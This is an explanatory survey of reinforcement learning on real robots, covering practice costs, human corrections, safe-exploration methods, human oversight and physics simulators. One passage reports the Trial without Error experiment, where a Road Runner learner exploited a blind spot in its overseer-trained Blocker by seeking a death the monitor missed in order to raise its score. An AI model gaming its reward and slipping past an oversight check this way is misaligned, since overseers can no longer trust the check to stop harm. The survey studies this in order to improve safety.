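The score of 0.95 includes partial credit, so it differs from the share of attempts that succeeded. For the long tasks, assessors scored each of five to eight steps separately and gave half marks for a step that needed a second try. The average score on these tasks was 0.91. If a robot completes each of six steps 91% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all six in 57% of attempts.

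### More robots and more human help

Using more robots can shorten training time, but it does not necessarily reduce the total amount of practice. *SOP* (2026), an earlier project on AgiBot machines, compared fleets of different sizes on shop restocking. The third column is the number of robots multiplied by the elapsed time.

| Robots | Minutes to reach 80% success | Robot-minutes | Success after 180 minutes |
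|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 174 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 253 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 287 | 92.5% |

Four robots reached 80% success 2.4 times as fast as one, but used 65% more robot time. The developers call this near-linear scaling, which overstates the speedup. The larger fleet did have a better policy at the end of the three hours.

The best results in this project came from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. In HG-DAgger, a person takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the model learns to copy the correction. Ten robots trained this way for three hours reached success rates of 94% to 98% on restocking, laundry and box assembly. RECAP did less well on the same system, especially on restocking, where it had to estimate values for many different objects.

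Corrections are valuable because they show what to do in the situations the robot gets into. In one comparison, another 80 hours of ordinary demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80%. A skilled demonstrator rarely misses a grasp three times in a row, so ordinary demonstrations contain little about how to recover from repeated misses.

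Wang and colleagues later found an advantage for reinforcement learning on long tasks. Their method averaged 0.91 on four long tasks, against 0.73 for HG-DAgger, which learns from human corrections. On restocking the two were close, at 0.99 and 0.96. Human corrections may be enough for a short task, where the result of a mistake soon follows it. On a task of several minutes, a learned value function can connect the final result to a choice made much earlier.

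### Controls, tests and company claims

Real workplaces also change during training, so some trials have to serve as a control. *KinetIQ Ascend*, a post by the company Humanoid about training its robots, describes a run in which the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. The robots used a frozen copy of the original policy in about a tenth of the attempts, and its reward rose just as much. Nobody could have told from the learning curve alone that training had not improved the policy.

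The company claims that reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 80% to 98% for handing over items and from 78% to 99% for lifting containers, with "only days of robot time". It also says that heavy loads and round-the-clock operation increase wear, and that exploration makes this worse. The figures are the company's own, and "days" doesn't specify how many robots took part or how many attempts they made.

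Humanoid is aiming for 99.9% success. It is confident because its real learning curve has so far followed a simulated one that went on to reach 100%, but the hardest part of the real curve is still an extrapolation. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a robot would have to complete about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure.

Less ambitious comparisons also take a lot of robot time. Distinguishing a policy with a 96% success rate from one with a 98% success rate takes about 580 attempts with each, again at two standard errors. If each attempt takes five minutes, the test takes 97 robot-hours, more than the fleet of 16 robots spent on live practice. Many published tests use 50 attempts, which is plenty to show a rise from 20% to 65% but far too few to rank policies that both succeed more than 90% of the time.

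### What the robot hours leave out

The hours of practice supply only the last part of the data behind these policies. Amin and colleagues report that their model's pretraining used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and several kinds of robot. Ten thousand hours is more than a year of continuous operation. For a user who can obtain the finished model, somebody else has already done that work, and each new task spreads it over more uses. But pretraining also limits what practice can achieve. In *SOP*, models that started with more pretraining data were still better after the same amount of practice.

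For a machine unlike any in the recordings, there may be no useful model to start from. In that case, the grasping projects, with their hundreds of thousands of attempts, are a better guide to the time, equipment and labour needed than an afternoon's work with an Ethernet cable.

A count of robot hours also leaves out human labour. In *RL Token*, an operator decided when to hand control to the learner, could take over during an attempt, and marked each attempt as a success or failure. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on people for scoring, corrections and resets. An hour of supervised practice also takes an hour of the supervisor's time, and an attempt that ends badly may take more.

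Published speeds are also hard to compare because papers measure them differently. The throughput figures in *SOP* leave out the time people spent on resets and count every attempt that ends, including failures. Amin and colleagues count only successes, so a robot that quickly fails every attempt would score zero on their measure but could score well on the one in *SOP*.

Most of these results are for narrow tasks. Xu and colleagues trained a separate small policy for each task, and many of their tests began just before the difficult part, with the object already in the gripper. When the robot had to do the whole task, its success rates were lower because of errors in earlier stages. Amin and colleagues also trained a specialized policy for each job and tested it in the setting where it was trained. Wang and colleagues' shared model covers eight tasks on one type of robot, which is broader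 but still a small part of what a general-purpose robot would have to do.

### Where trials cannot be hurried

Robots can practise at night, and their owners can buy more of them. In Wang and colleagues' fleet, a new policy typically reached the robots 38 seconds after the central computer released it. In medicine, a trial lasts as long as the treatment takes to work, and nobody can return a patient to the starting state. Suppose a clinic is learning a rule for adjusting a drug, and each result takes six months to appear. Even if a thousand patients start on the same day, a clinic that waits for their results before each revision can revise the rule only twice a year, so ten revisions take five years.

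Health programmes on mobile phones get results faster, but they have few participants. In 2019, Predrag Klasnja and colleagues published a trial of an app called HeartSteps, which 44 adults used for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app chose at random whether to send a suggestion to be more active, and the researchers counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. Suggestions to walk increased the count by 24% on average, but the effect faded over the weeks, so a rule learned from the first week could be wrong by the sixth.

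The trial could include at most 9,240 of these decisions, fewer than 2% of the number of grasps in QT-Opt. They were also less informative than decisions from 9,240 different people would have been, because each person's responses resemble one another. Researchers can pool data from robots of the same model because the robots' bodies and responses are nearly identical. People differ more, and a rule fitted to one participant could use only that person's 210 decisions.

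## Harm done while learning in the real world, and ways to limit it

A badly timed walking suggestion does an app user little harm, but a wrong drug dose can seriously harm a patient. A learner that judges actions only by their results has to give a harmful dose at least once to learn that it is harmful. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that a learner that explores at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable.

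*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that the usual ways of exploring are not designed to avoid such states. Under the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, a robot that prefers the detour still takes the ledge on one trip in 20. In 10,000 trips, it crosses the ledge about 500 times and, if each crossing carries a 5% risk of falling, falls about 25 times.

This calculation assumes somebody repairs the robot after each fall. If the first fall destroys the robot, it lasts 400 trips on average and earns about 2,400, while 10,000 detours would have earned 60,000. That loss is much larger than the score of −100 for a fall.

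Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call such irreparable errors catastrophes. They note that nearly all learning theory assumes these errors cannot happen. Some proofs assume that the agent is reset after every episode, and others that it can reach any state from any other. Neither assumption holds for a car that has crashed.

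### Walking beside a cliff

The choice of learning method affects how often an agent falls during learning, even when every fall is reversible. In a standard textbook experiment, an agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Stepping onto any of them scores −100 and sends the agent back to the start, and every other move scores −1. The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while a path along the top row takes 17. The agent follows the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1 and learns by either Q-learning or Sarsa.

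Where Q-learning's update has a maximum, Sarsa's has the value of one particular next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where *a′* is the action that the agent actually takes next, even if it is a random one. The name spells out the five items in the update: state, action, reward, state, action.

On a square beside the cliff, the agent moves at random 10% of the time, and one in four of those moves leads over the edge, so its chance of falling is 2.5%. Sarsa's estimates include this risk, which lowers the expected score by about 2.5 points per square, or 25 for all ten squares. The top row takes only four extra moves, so Sarsa learns to keep away from the edge.

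Q-learning's target assumes the agent will make the best move from the next square onward, so its estimates don't account for later random steps. It learns the 13-move path, which would be best if the agent stopped exploring. While the agent explores, it falls on more than a fifth of its walks along the edge. Q-learning's total reward settles at roughly −50 per episode, compared with roughly −25 for Sarsa.

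If the designer gradually reduces ε to zero, both methods end up on the short path. Sarsa also doesn't prevent the first fall, because it learns about the cliff from falls, as Q-learning does. At the fork between the ledge and the detour, the two methods make identical updates, because the trip ends after one choice and there is no next action.

### Limits on average harm

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm separate from reward. Each step produces a cost *c* as well as a reward *r*, and the task is to maximize

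E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d,

where E is the average over possible runs and *d* is the designer's limit.

Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and a reward of 0 instead of −100. The average reward is then 9.5 for the ledge and 6 for the detour, so only a limit on falls keeps the robot from always taking the ledge. If the limit is 0.01 falls per trip and the ledge has a 5% risk of a fall, the robot may take the ledge on 20% of its trips. It would then fall about 100 times in 10,000 trips, which the limit allows.

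Training can add more falls. A common method multiplies the cost by a number λ (lambda) and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Here the ledge's score, 9.5 − 0.05λ, drops to the detour's 6 when λ reaches 70. If λ starts at 0 and changes after each trip by the difference between cost and limit, it rises by 0.04 per trip on average and takes about 1,750 trips to reach 70. A robot that always takes the better-scoring route uses the ledge on all of those trips and falls about 88 times. Changing λ ten times as fast would cut this to about nine falls, but λ would swing more widely around 70.

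Some methods guarantee that the agent satisfies a constraint throughout training, even though the constraint is unknown at first. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), two of them rely on strong assumptions: the agent must know a safe policy from the start, return periodically to a starting state, and observe how bad each step is. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) adds that such methods generally need a limit on how bad any one step can be, and a safe policy that meets the constraint by a known margin.

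That margin lets the robot explore. Because it never falls on the detour, a 1% limit on falls allows it to try an unknown route on one trip in 100, even if that route always ends in a fall. Its expected rate of falls stays within the limit, yet it could fall 100 times in 10,000 trips. This kind of guarantee suits harms that an owner can add up, such as wear or wasted energy. It offers little reassurance where a single accident could kill someone.

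### Filters on single actions

A shield checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that could lead to harm. It can protect even an untrained policy that moves at random. But it has to predict what an action will do, so somebody must supply a model of the danger. It must also act early enough for the robot to stop. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs a metre to stop, so a shield that only forbids crossing an edge would intervene too late.

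A control barrier function turns the safety margin into a formula. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary, such as the robot's distance from the edge. The controller then allows only actions for which

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) h(present state),

where κ (kappa) is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.2, a robot 50 cm from the edge may move at most 10 cm closer on the next step, then 8 cm, then 6.4 cm. It can approach the edge but never cross it. If the policy proposes a larger move, the controller substitutes the nearest one that the formula allows.

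The formula applies to the predicted next state. When the robot is 10 cm from the edge, the formula allows a 2 cm move, but if the robot then slides another 9 cm on a wet stone, it falls. A designer who knows the largest possible slide can subtract it from the predicted distance. The robot may still fall if this allowance is too small, and it may never step onto the ledge if the allowance is too large.

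Shields and constrained methods can protect hardware from serious collisions, but *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they often need special equipment and coordination between several robots. Its method uses simple geometric rules instead, and when the robot stops making progress, it replays successful pieces of a human demonstration. This is easier to set up, but someone still has to know which positions are dangerous.

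In another design, the policy controls the robot until the robot leaves a safe region, and then a recovery controller takes over. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports fewer falls during training with this design in a simulation of the four-legged Go1 robot, but the method has not yet been tested on hardware. It depends on a hand-designed safe region and a recovery controller that can fail, and its developers report failures in stress tests that added noise to the actions. They also state that the method does not replace emergency stops or human supervision.

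*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) includes simulated and hardware experiments. In one set, a ground robot started in a safe region in each of eight environments, where a programmed function determined how dangerous each point was. The robot consistently reached its goal without exceeding the safety threshold. This result supports the method's logic, but real ground may not vary as smoothly as a programmed function.

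### A person who can intervene

A person may recognize a danger that nobody can specify in advance. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) watched a learner play three Atari games, slowed down enough for a person to keep up. They replaced each catastrophic move with a safe one before it took effect, and the learner received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker, which imitated their decisions, took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

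The researchers chose which events counted as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. In each game, the learner could still avoid the catastrophe at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths continued, but oversight cut their rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

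An early version of the Road Runner Blocker worked well for about 16 million frames. Then the learner began going to the top right corner of the screen and waiting for the Coyote to kill it. A well-timed death let it repeat the first level, where it scored more than on the second, and the Blocker apparently did not detect the danger in that unusual position. When a catastrophe increases the score, trial and error leads the learner towards dangers the Blocker misses. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the overseer's 20,000 labelled frames. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

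The researchers also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong the penalty was larger than anything the learner could win, yet catastrophes continued at a low rate. The network had learned to avoid them, but further training partly erased what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. It stopped attempting such moves only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice. Removing the protection while a robot is still learning is therefore risky, even if the robot has behaved well for a long time.

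The cost of human oversight is

C = t × ρ × N,

where *t* is the time a person needs per observation, ρ (rho) is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the learner had mostly stopped attempting catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. A learner that was this careful from the start would have needed 110 days of uninterrupted watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a learner might take 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

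So when a learner gets into danger less often, a person has to watch it for longer to collect each example of danger. At the fork, where exploration causes 25 falls in 10,000 trips, collecting 120 examples would take 48,000 trips. At one minute per trip, someone would have to watch for 800 hours.

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used similar supervision in *Learning to Drive in a Day*. A safety driver sat in a small electric car while it learned to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the driver took control or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The value of a state therefore corresponded to the expected distance the car would travel before the driver had to step in.

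The best version drove the whole road without help after 11 training episodes, which covered 195.5 metres and took 15 minutes. It used a second network to compress the camera image. A version that learned directly from the pixels trained for 35 episodes over 37 minutes, and the driver had to intervene once in its test. Driving straight ahead at constant speed led to 11 interventions, so the road required some steering.

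This kind of supervision is harder at higher speeds. If a driver takes one second to react, the car travels 2.8 metres in that time at 10 km/h and 28 metres at 100 km/h. Kendall and colleagues chose their learning settings in a simulator beforehand, so the 15 minutes exclude much of the trial and error. They expected learning to become harder as the car improved, because rarer interventions would provide less information.

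Robots practising in 2026 still have people standing by to take over, as in *RL Token*. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives more of this work to a second program, which decides when to intervene, chooses the correction and returns control to the policy. The program learns alongside the policy, but a person can still take over from both. The paper also describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. The learner can then benefit even if the person's correction was clumsy, because the penalty depends only on the person's decision to intervene.

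### Learning from a log

Offline reinforcement learning learns only from a log of past trials and makes no new ones. The log must cover every action that the new policy might take in each state. The 500 ledge crossings that exploration produced in 10,000 trips are enough to estimate the ledge's value with a standard error of about 1.1. A log containing only detours gives no information about that value.

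A neural network estimates a value for the ledge anyway. In live training, the robot would try an overrated action and the result would correct the estimate. Offline training lacks this correction, so Q-learning's overestimation bias does more damage.

Offline methods therefore tend to be pessimistic. They keep the new policy close to the logged one or lower the estimates for rarely logged actions, which is the opposite of an exploration bonus. Suppose the log contains 20 crossings and no falls, with an average score of 10. Even if the fall risk were 14%, there would be a one in 20 chance of seeing no falls, and the ledge would then be worth about −5, so a cautious learner stays on the detour. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below the break-even 3.6% would take 81 crossings without a fall.

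A log can also understate risk because the operators who produced it were careful. If they used the ledge only in dry weather and did not record the weather, the fall risk might appear to be 1% and the ledge's value 8.9. A policy that took the ledge in all weather would fall more than 1% of the time.

Testing the new policy on the log is difficult because the runs have to be reweighted to reflect what the new policy would have done. In one textbook example, the logged policy chooses left or right with equal probability, and the new policy always chooses left. Going left has a 10% chance of ending the run with a reward of 1, and otherwise returns the agent to the same place. The new policy's true value is 1. But each logged step to the left doubles a run's weight, so a run of ten such steps counts 1,024 times, and the simplest estimate still fluctuates after millions of runs. Dividing by the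 sum of the weights solves the problem here, but it generally introduces bias.

Live practice can still improve a policy substantially, as it did for the QT-Opt grasping policy. The first run of a policy trained offline is also a real trial, and the robot may need the same protections as in any other trial.

### Whether learning can be free of harm

All of these protections use information that the learner did not gain from its own mistakes. The learner must get such information from somewhere. Suppose one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. The learner has to guess, so no method can guarantee a good result. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

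Some definitions of success hide the problem by comparing the learner only with the best policy from its current state. A learner stuck in Hell, where every action is equally bad, would therefore count as optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) also concludes that the familiar goals for safe exploration are unsuitable.

The argument is sound for a learner that knows nothing about untried actions. A survey, *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), goes too far when it calls some safety violations inevitable without full knowledge of the environment or perfect prior knowledge. A robot that knows only that the detour is safe can avoid every fall by always taking it, although it will learn nothing about the ledge. Knowledge about similar cases can also reveal a danger that nobody has encountered. Saunders and colleagues give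 the example of chemists, who avoid certain chemicals even if no human has ever been exposed to them.

A robot can also learn safely in the real world with only partial knowledge of what its actions will do. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) starts with a set of safe states and a limit on how much an action's result can differ between nearby states. Suppose a robot steps and lands 20 cm ahead, and starting 10 cm to one side can shift the landing point by at most 15 cm. The robot can safely take the same step from there if all the ground within 15 cm of the expected landing point is safe. Each step adds to what the robot knows, so the area known to be safe can grow without an accident. But a hidden patch of ice would break the limit, and the robot cannot test for ice on ground it has not touched.

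The accuracy of an agent's initial estimate of the dangers affects both how safely and how quickly it learns. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent with a highly accurate estimate almost never entered an unsafe state and came close to the best policy sooner than agents with other settings. However, according to the paper, guaranteeing safety may leave parts of the environment unexplored.

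Liaw and Plaut study a learner that can always decline to act and receive a reward of 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner has a policy that does well in familiar situations, and the policy's reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. Their method acts only in situations within a certain distance of familiar ones, and only where the evidence does not already show that acting is harmful. It still makes mistakes, but the distance limits their size. If the situations all come from one fixed distribution, the average loss compared with perfect choices goes to zero.

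They prove that no method can promise this if every situation is far from familiar. For example, suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and acting is worth either 1 every time or −999 every time. Acting once would reveal which but might lose 999, while never acting might forgo a total of 1,000.

A mentor can provide the knowledge a learner lacks. Plaut and colleagues (2024) calculate the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying the chances at each step. A 99.9% chance per step leaves a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% of getting through 10,000. They prove that, in the worst case, a learner either keeps asking for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a program could learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes, the learner can become nearly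 as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to earning high reward in an environment without resets. Their guarantee becomes much weaker as *n*, the number of measurements needed to describe a state, increases. The bound on the average loss over *T* steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), so halving it takes 64 times as many steps when *n* is 2 and about four million times as many when *n* is 10. A walking robot has more than ten joint angles and speeds, so the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but doesn't make it practical for such a robot.

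A simulator could supply some of the knowledge in advance. Saunders and colleagues suggested training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes, which would quickly give a human overseer many examples. But they thought it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, and they considered tasks involving people the most safety-critical.

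## Building a simulator and training in it

A simulated board game, like Michie's noughts and crosses, has no reality gap because the rules fully define the game. A simulator of a physical system can only approximate it, and much of the work of building the simulator is choosing what to leave out.

### Games with exact rules

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. After each roll of the dice, the program tried every legal move and chose the one leading to the position with the highest estimate. It then shifted its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, correcting by prediction error as Q-learning does. The simulation was exact even though dice are random, because their probabilities are known. The dice also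 took the program into varied positions without any deliberate exploration.

An early version of the backgammon program TD-Gammon started with no knowledge of good play, trained on 300,000 games, and became about as strong as the best earlier programs. A later version, with hand-designed inputs and 1.5 million training games, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games.

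AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used the rules of chess, shogi and Go both to generate practice games and to look ahead through hundreds of possible continuations before each move. Its neural network then learned to predict the moves that this search favoured and the eventual winner. For chess, about 5,000 specialized processors ran 44 million games in nine hours, or some 1,360 a second. Two people playing one-hour games without a break would need about 5,000 years to play that many. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

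A policy trained with exact rules can still have flaws, because it depends on which positions came up during training. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 90% of its games, eventually by surrounding and capturing ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo had wrongly evaluated as safe.

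### One step of simulated physics

To simulate a robot, engineers write down its equations of motion, and a program called a physics engine solves them in short time steps. In each step, MuJoCo, a widely used engine, computes accelerations from the current state and the motor commands, then uses them to advance the state by a fixed interval. A simulator for reinforcement learning also turns the policy's action into motor forces before this calculation and produces the next observation and the reward after it.

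The policy of a walking robot often outputs a target angle for each joint. A controller then computes a torque, or turning force, such as

torque = k₁ (target angle − actual angle) − k₂ (joint speed),

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that set how hard the motor pulls towards the target and how strongly it resists fast motion. The simplest simulators assume that the motor delivers exactly this torque. The motors of the four-legged robot ANYmal contain springs, which make their response hard to describe with equations. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used a neural network to predict the torque. Simulators rarely include the battery, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, although its voltage drops under load and reduces the torque available.

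The physics engine combines the motor torques with gravity and joint friction to calculate how the robot's parts accelerate. It usually treats every part as perfectly rigid, so a few angles and speeds describe the whole robot, but real limbs bend slightly and gears have some play.

The engine next handles contacts. It first looks for bodies that touch or overlap, and simple shapes make this search much faster. Rudin and colleagues kept collision shapes only for ANYmal's feet, shanks, knees and body. Another common shortcut is to wrap an object in a convex hull, a shape with no hollows. But the hull of a cup is solid, so a simulated finger cannot reach inside, even though the cup is drawn with an opening.

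The engine then has to find forces that keep the bodies apart and obey the laws of friction. It must solve for them all at once, because a force at one foot changes the load on the others. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the usual form of this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. MuJoCo solves an easier version in which contacts are slightly soft. As a result, a foot that carries weight sinks a little into the floor, and a force can act on a sliding foot just before it touches.

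To integrate the motion, the engine adds each acceleration times the step length to the speed, then adds the new speed times the step length to the position. More elaborate formulas follow curved motion more accurately but need more computation.

Finally, the simulator computes what the robot's sensors would read. It can take a joint angle directly from the state and add some random noise, but it has to render a camera image. The reward is a formula applied to the state.

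### The price of a shorter step

A simulated foot that comes down at 1 metre per second moves 5 mm in a 5 ms time step. If the engine checks for overlap only at the end of each time step, the foot may be almost 5 mm inside the floor before the engine applies a force to push it out. A 1 ms time step reduces this to 1 mm but takes five times as many steps per simulated second.

Stiff contacts can also make the simulation unstable. Suppose the floor acts as a spring with no damping, and a robot standing on it sinks by a distance *d*. With the integration method described above, the motion stays stable only if the time step *h* satisfies

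h < 2√(d/g),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. If the robot sinks 1 mm, the step can be up to about 20 ms. If it sinks a hundredth of that, the limit is about 2 ms. A floor that is 100 times as stiff therefore takes ten times as much computing. Longer steps make the robot bounce higher and higher until the numbers are meaningless. MuJoCo has an optional integrator that keeps stiff parts stable at any step length, though a stable result can still be inaccurate.

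Rudin and colleagues simulated ANYmal in physics steps of 5 ms, four per policy decision, because the network that modelled the motors became unstable with longer steps. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) needed ten steps of 2 ms per decision to keep a muscle-driven model of the human body stable. The household robot tasks in *BiGym 2.0* (2026) use 20 steps of 1 ms. All three policies act 50 times a second, but the household simulation runs five times as many physics steps per decision as the ANYmal simulation. A single copy of the household simulation runs at 7 to 11 times real time, or 4 to 6 times with three small camera images per decision.

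### Thousands of robots on one processor

A graphics processor (GPU) performs the same calculation on many sets of numbers at once, which suits a simulator that runs thousands of copies of one robot. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated copies of the ANYmal robot and the learning on a single GPU, so the data never had to move to another processor. Each copy started on easy ground and moved to a harder patch when it crossed its current one. On stairs, the step height increased from 5 cm at the easiest level to 20 cm at the hardest. A robot that covered less than half the required distance moved back to an easier patch.

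The policy learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and on slopes, stairs and obstacles in under 20 minutes. Earlier projects had trained policies for rough ground in 12 to 120 hours, though their tasks and standards of robustness differed. In simulation, the robot climbed 20 cm stairs almost every time. The researchers then transferred the policy to a real ANYmal without further training, and the robot went up and down stairs and over obstacles. They limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second because the map it built from laser measurements was less reliable at higher speeds. They show examples of the real robot walking but give no success rate for it.

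The rate at which a simulator exchanges real time for simulated time is

simulated hours per real hour = (steps per second across all copies) × (simulated seconds per step).

In the 20-minute run, each copy took 24 steps between policy updates, and there were 1,500 updates. Together the copies took 147 million steps of 0.02 seconds each, or 819 hours of walking, which is about 2,460 simulated hours per real hour. Each copy walked for only 12 simulated minutes during the run, which is slower than real time, so the speedup came entirely from running many copies at once.

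Adding simulated robots helps only up to a point. With the same amount of data per update, 16,384 robots would take six time steps each, or 0.12 seconds of walking, which is too short to show whether a foot was well placed. Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered when each robot took fewer than about 25 time steps between updates. For this task, 2,048 to 4,096 robots gave the best balance of speed and quality.

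### Speeds in 2026

Simulators have since become faster. In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) timed several simulators running a model of the Unitree G1 humanoid robot on one consumer GPU. With collisions between all parts of the body, the fastest simulated 393,183 steps a second across 8,192 copies of the robot. Each step covered 0.02 seconds, so one real hour produced about 7,860 hours of simulated experience, or nearly 11 months. This figure excludes the time spent learning. With the software's usual random variations and default integrator, it falls to about 6,260 hours.

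Each copy in this test also ran at roughly the speed of a real robot. A GPU is a poor choice for one long run, because a single copy ran at only 3 to 8 times real time on the GPU, compared with 23 times on a conventional processor.

At the fastest of these speeds, 8,192 simulated robots could each cross the ledge once in a little over a minute. A real robot would take about 60 hours to make 1,020 crossings, an eighth as many. No technician would have to repair the 400 or so simulated robots that fell.

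These rates depend heavily on the amount of contact between objects. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators on physics alone, with steps of 10 ms. With 131,072 copies of a robot arm moving at random, Genesis ran 11.1 million steps a second, or 111,000 times real time. With stacks of 27 falling cubes, which keep hitting one another, it ran 22,340 steps a second, or 223 times real time. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab was six times slower than Genesis on the arm but 21 times faster on the cubes.

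The same shortcut can speed up one simulator much more than another. When Al-Hafez and colleagues allowed only contacts between the feet and the floor, one version of MuJoCo ran up to nine times as fast, because it checked 14 pairs of shapes at every step instead of 502. The speed of another version, which already discarded distant pairs, changed by less than 5%. *∇Mimic* (2026) describes an engine written for a single humanoid on flat ground. Training ran 4.7 times as fast as with a more general engine, and the policy improved by the same amount per update. But every new robot needs its own code, uneven ground needs further work, and the developers have not tested the policies on hardware.

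Published simulator speeds often measure different things. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning methods for robot hands, found that some speeds include the time spent on camera images or the learning update and others do not. The papers on 19 of the 47 methods with a named GPU simulator don't report how many copies of the simulation ran.

Parallel computation can also make a simulation hard to repeat. Zhang and colleagues tested seven simulators by running 16 identical copies of a scene in which a ball rolls into a stack of 2 cm cubes. In four of the simulators the copies ended differently, and in three of those the cubes' final positions differed between copies by 4 to 5 cm on average. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can vary, which changes the rounding, and collisions magnify the differences. This may add only a little noise to training, but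 it can prevent an engineer from reproducing a fault.

### What a simulator still costs

Someone has to build the simulator first. Suppose an engineer needs three months, or about 500 hours, to model the robot and the ledge. Testing on the real ledge would have taken 60 hours and 51 falls, so the simulator is worth building for this purpose only if falls are very expensive. It becomes well worth building if the owner has ten such sites or wants to try 50 versions of the policy.

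Shared software reduces how much of a simulator each research group has to build. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025) packages together tools for modelling motors, generating terrain and varying the physics, which NVIDIA says research groups had repeatedly rebuilt. It also converts robot models from several common file formats, but someone must first have made the model. Of the 15 simulators in Abuelsamen's survey, only seven come with a model of a hand. One of these is an invented claw, and the other six are versions of two commercial hands.

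Objects and scenes need models as well. Even for the ball and cubes, Zhang and colleagues had to specify the size of every object, the masses of the ball and cubes, and 12 numbers for friction and bounciness. They measured the material properties in a professional laboratory and still regarded the values as approximate. A kitchen contains hundreds of objects, and if the policy uses a camera, their models must also look like the real objects.

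Computing may be the smallest expense in training a simulated robot to walk. The 4,096 copies of ANYmal needed 6 gigabytes of GPU memory without graphics. Simulated hands once took far more computing. OpenAI's needed 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs to learn to turn a cube, but researchers later reproduced the result in a GPU simulator in under an hour on one GPU. However, designers usually have to revise the reward and train the policy again.

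Rudin and colleagues' reward had nine terms. The main one, per second of walking, was

exp(−‖v* − v‖² / 0.25),

where v* is the commanded horizontal velocity and v the actual one, in metres per second. It equals 1 when they match and falls to 0.37 when they differ by 0.5. Other terms penalized large torques, jerky motion, and knocks to the knees and shanks, and one rewarded longer steps. Early policies sometimes dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low, and the researchers adjusted the weights until the gait was suitable for the real robot. At 20 minutes per attempt, this kind of correction is practical.

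Such a reward is easy to compute in a simulator, which stores the body's exact velocity and every contact. A real robot has to estimate its velocity, and it would need sensors on its shanks or some indirect measure to count knocks to them. A reward for turning a cube in a hand may depend on the cube's exact position and speed, but on a real robot the fingers hide the cube from the camera.

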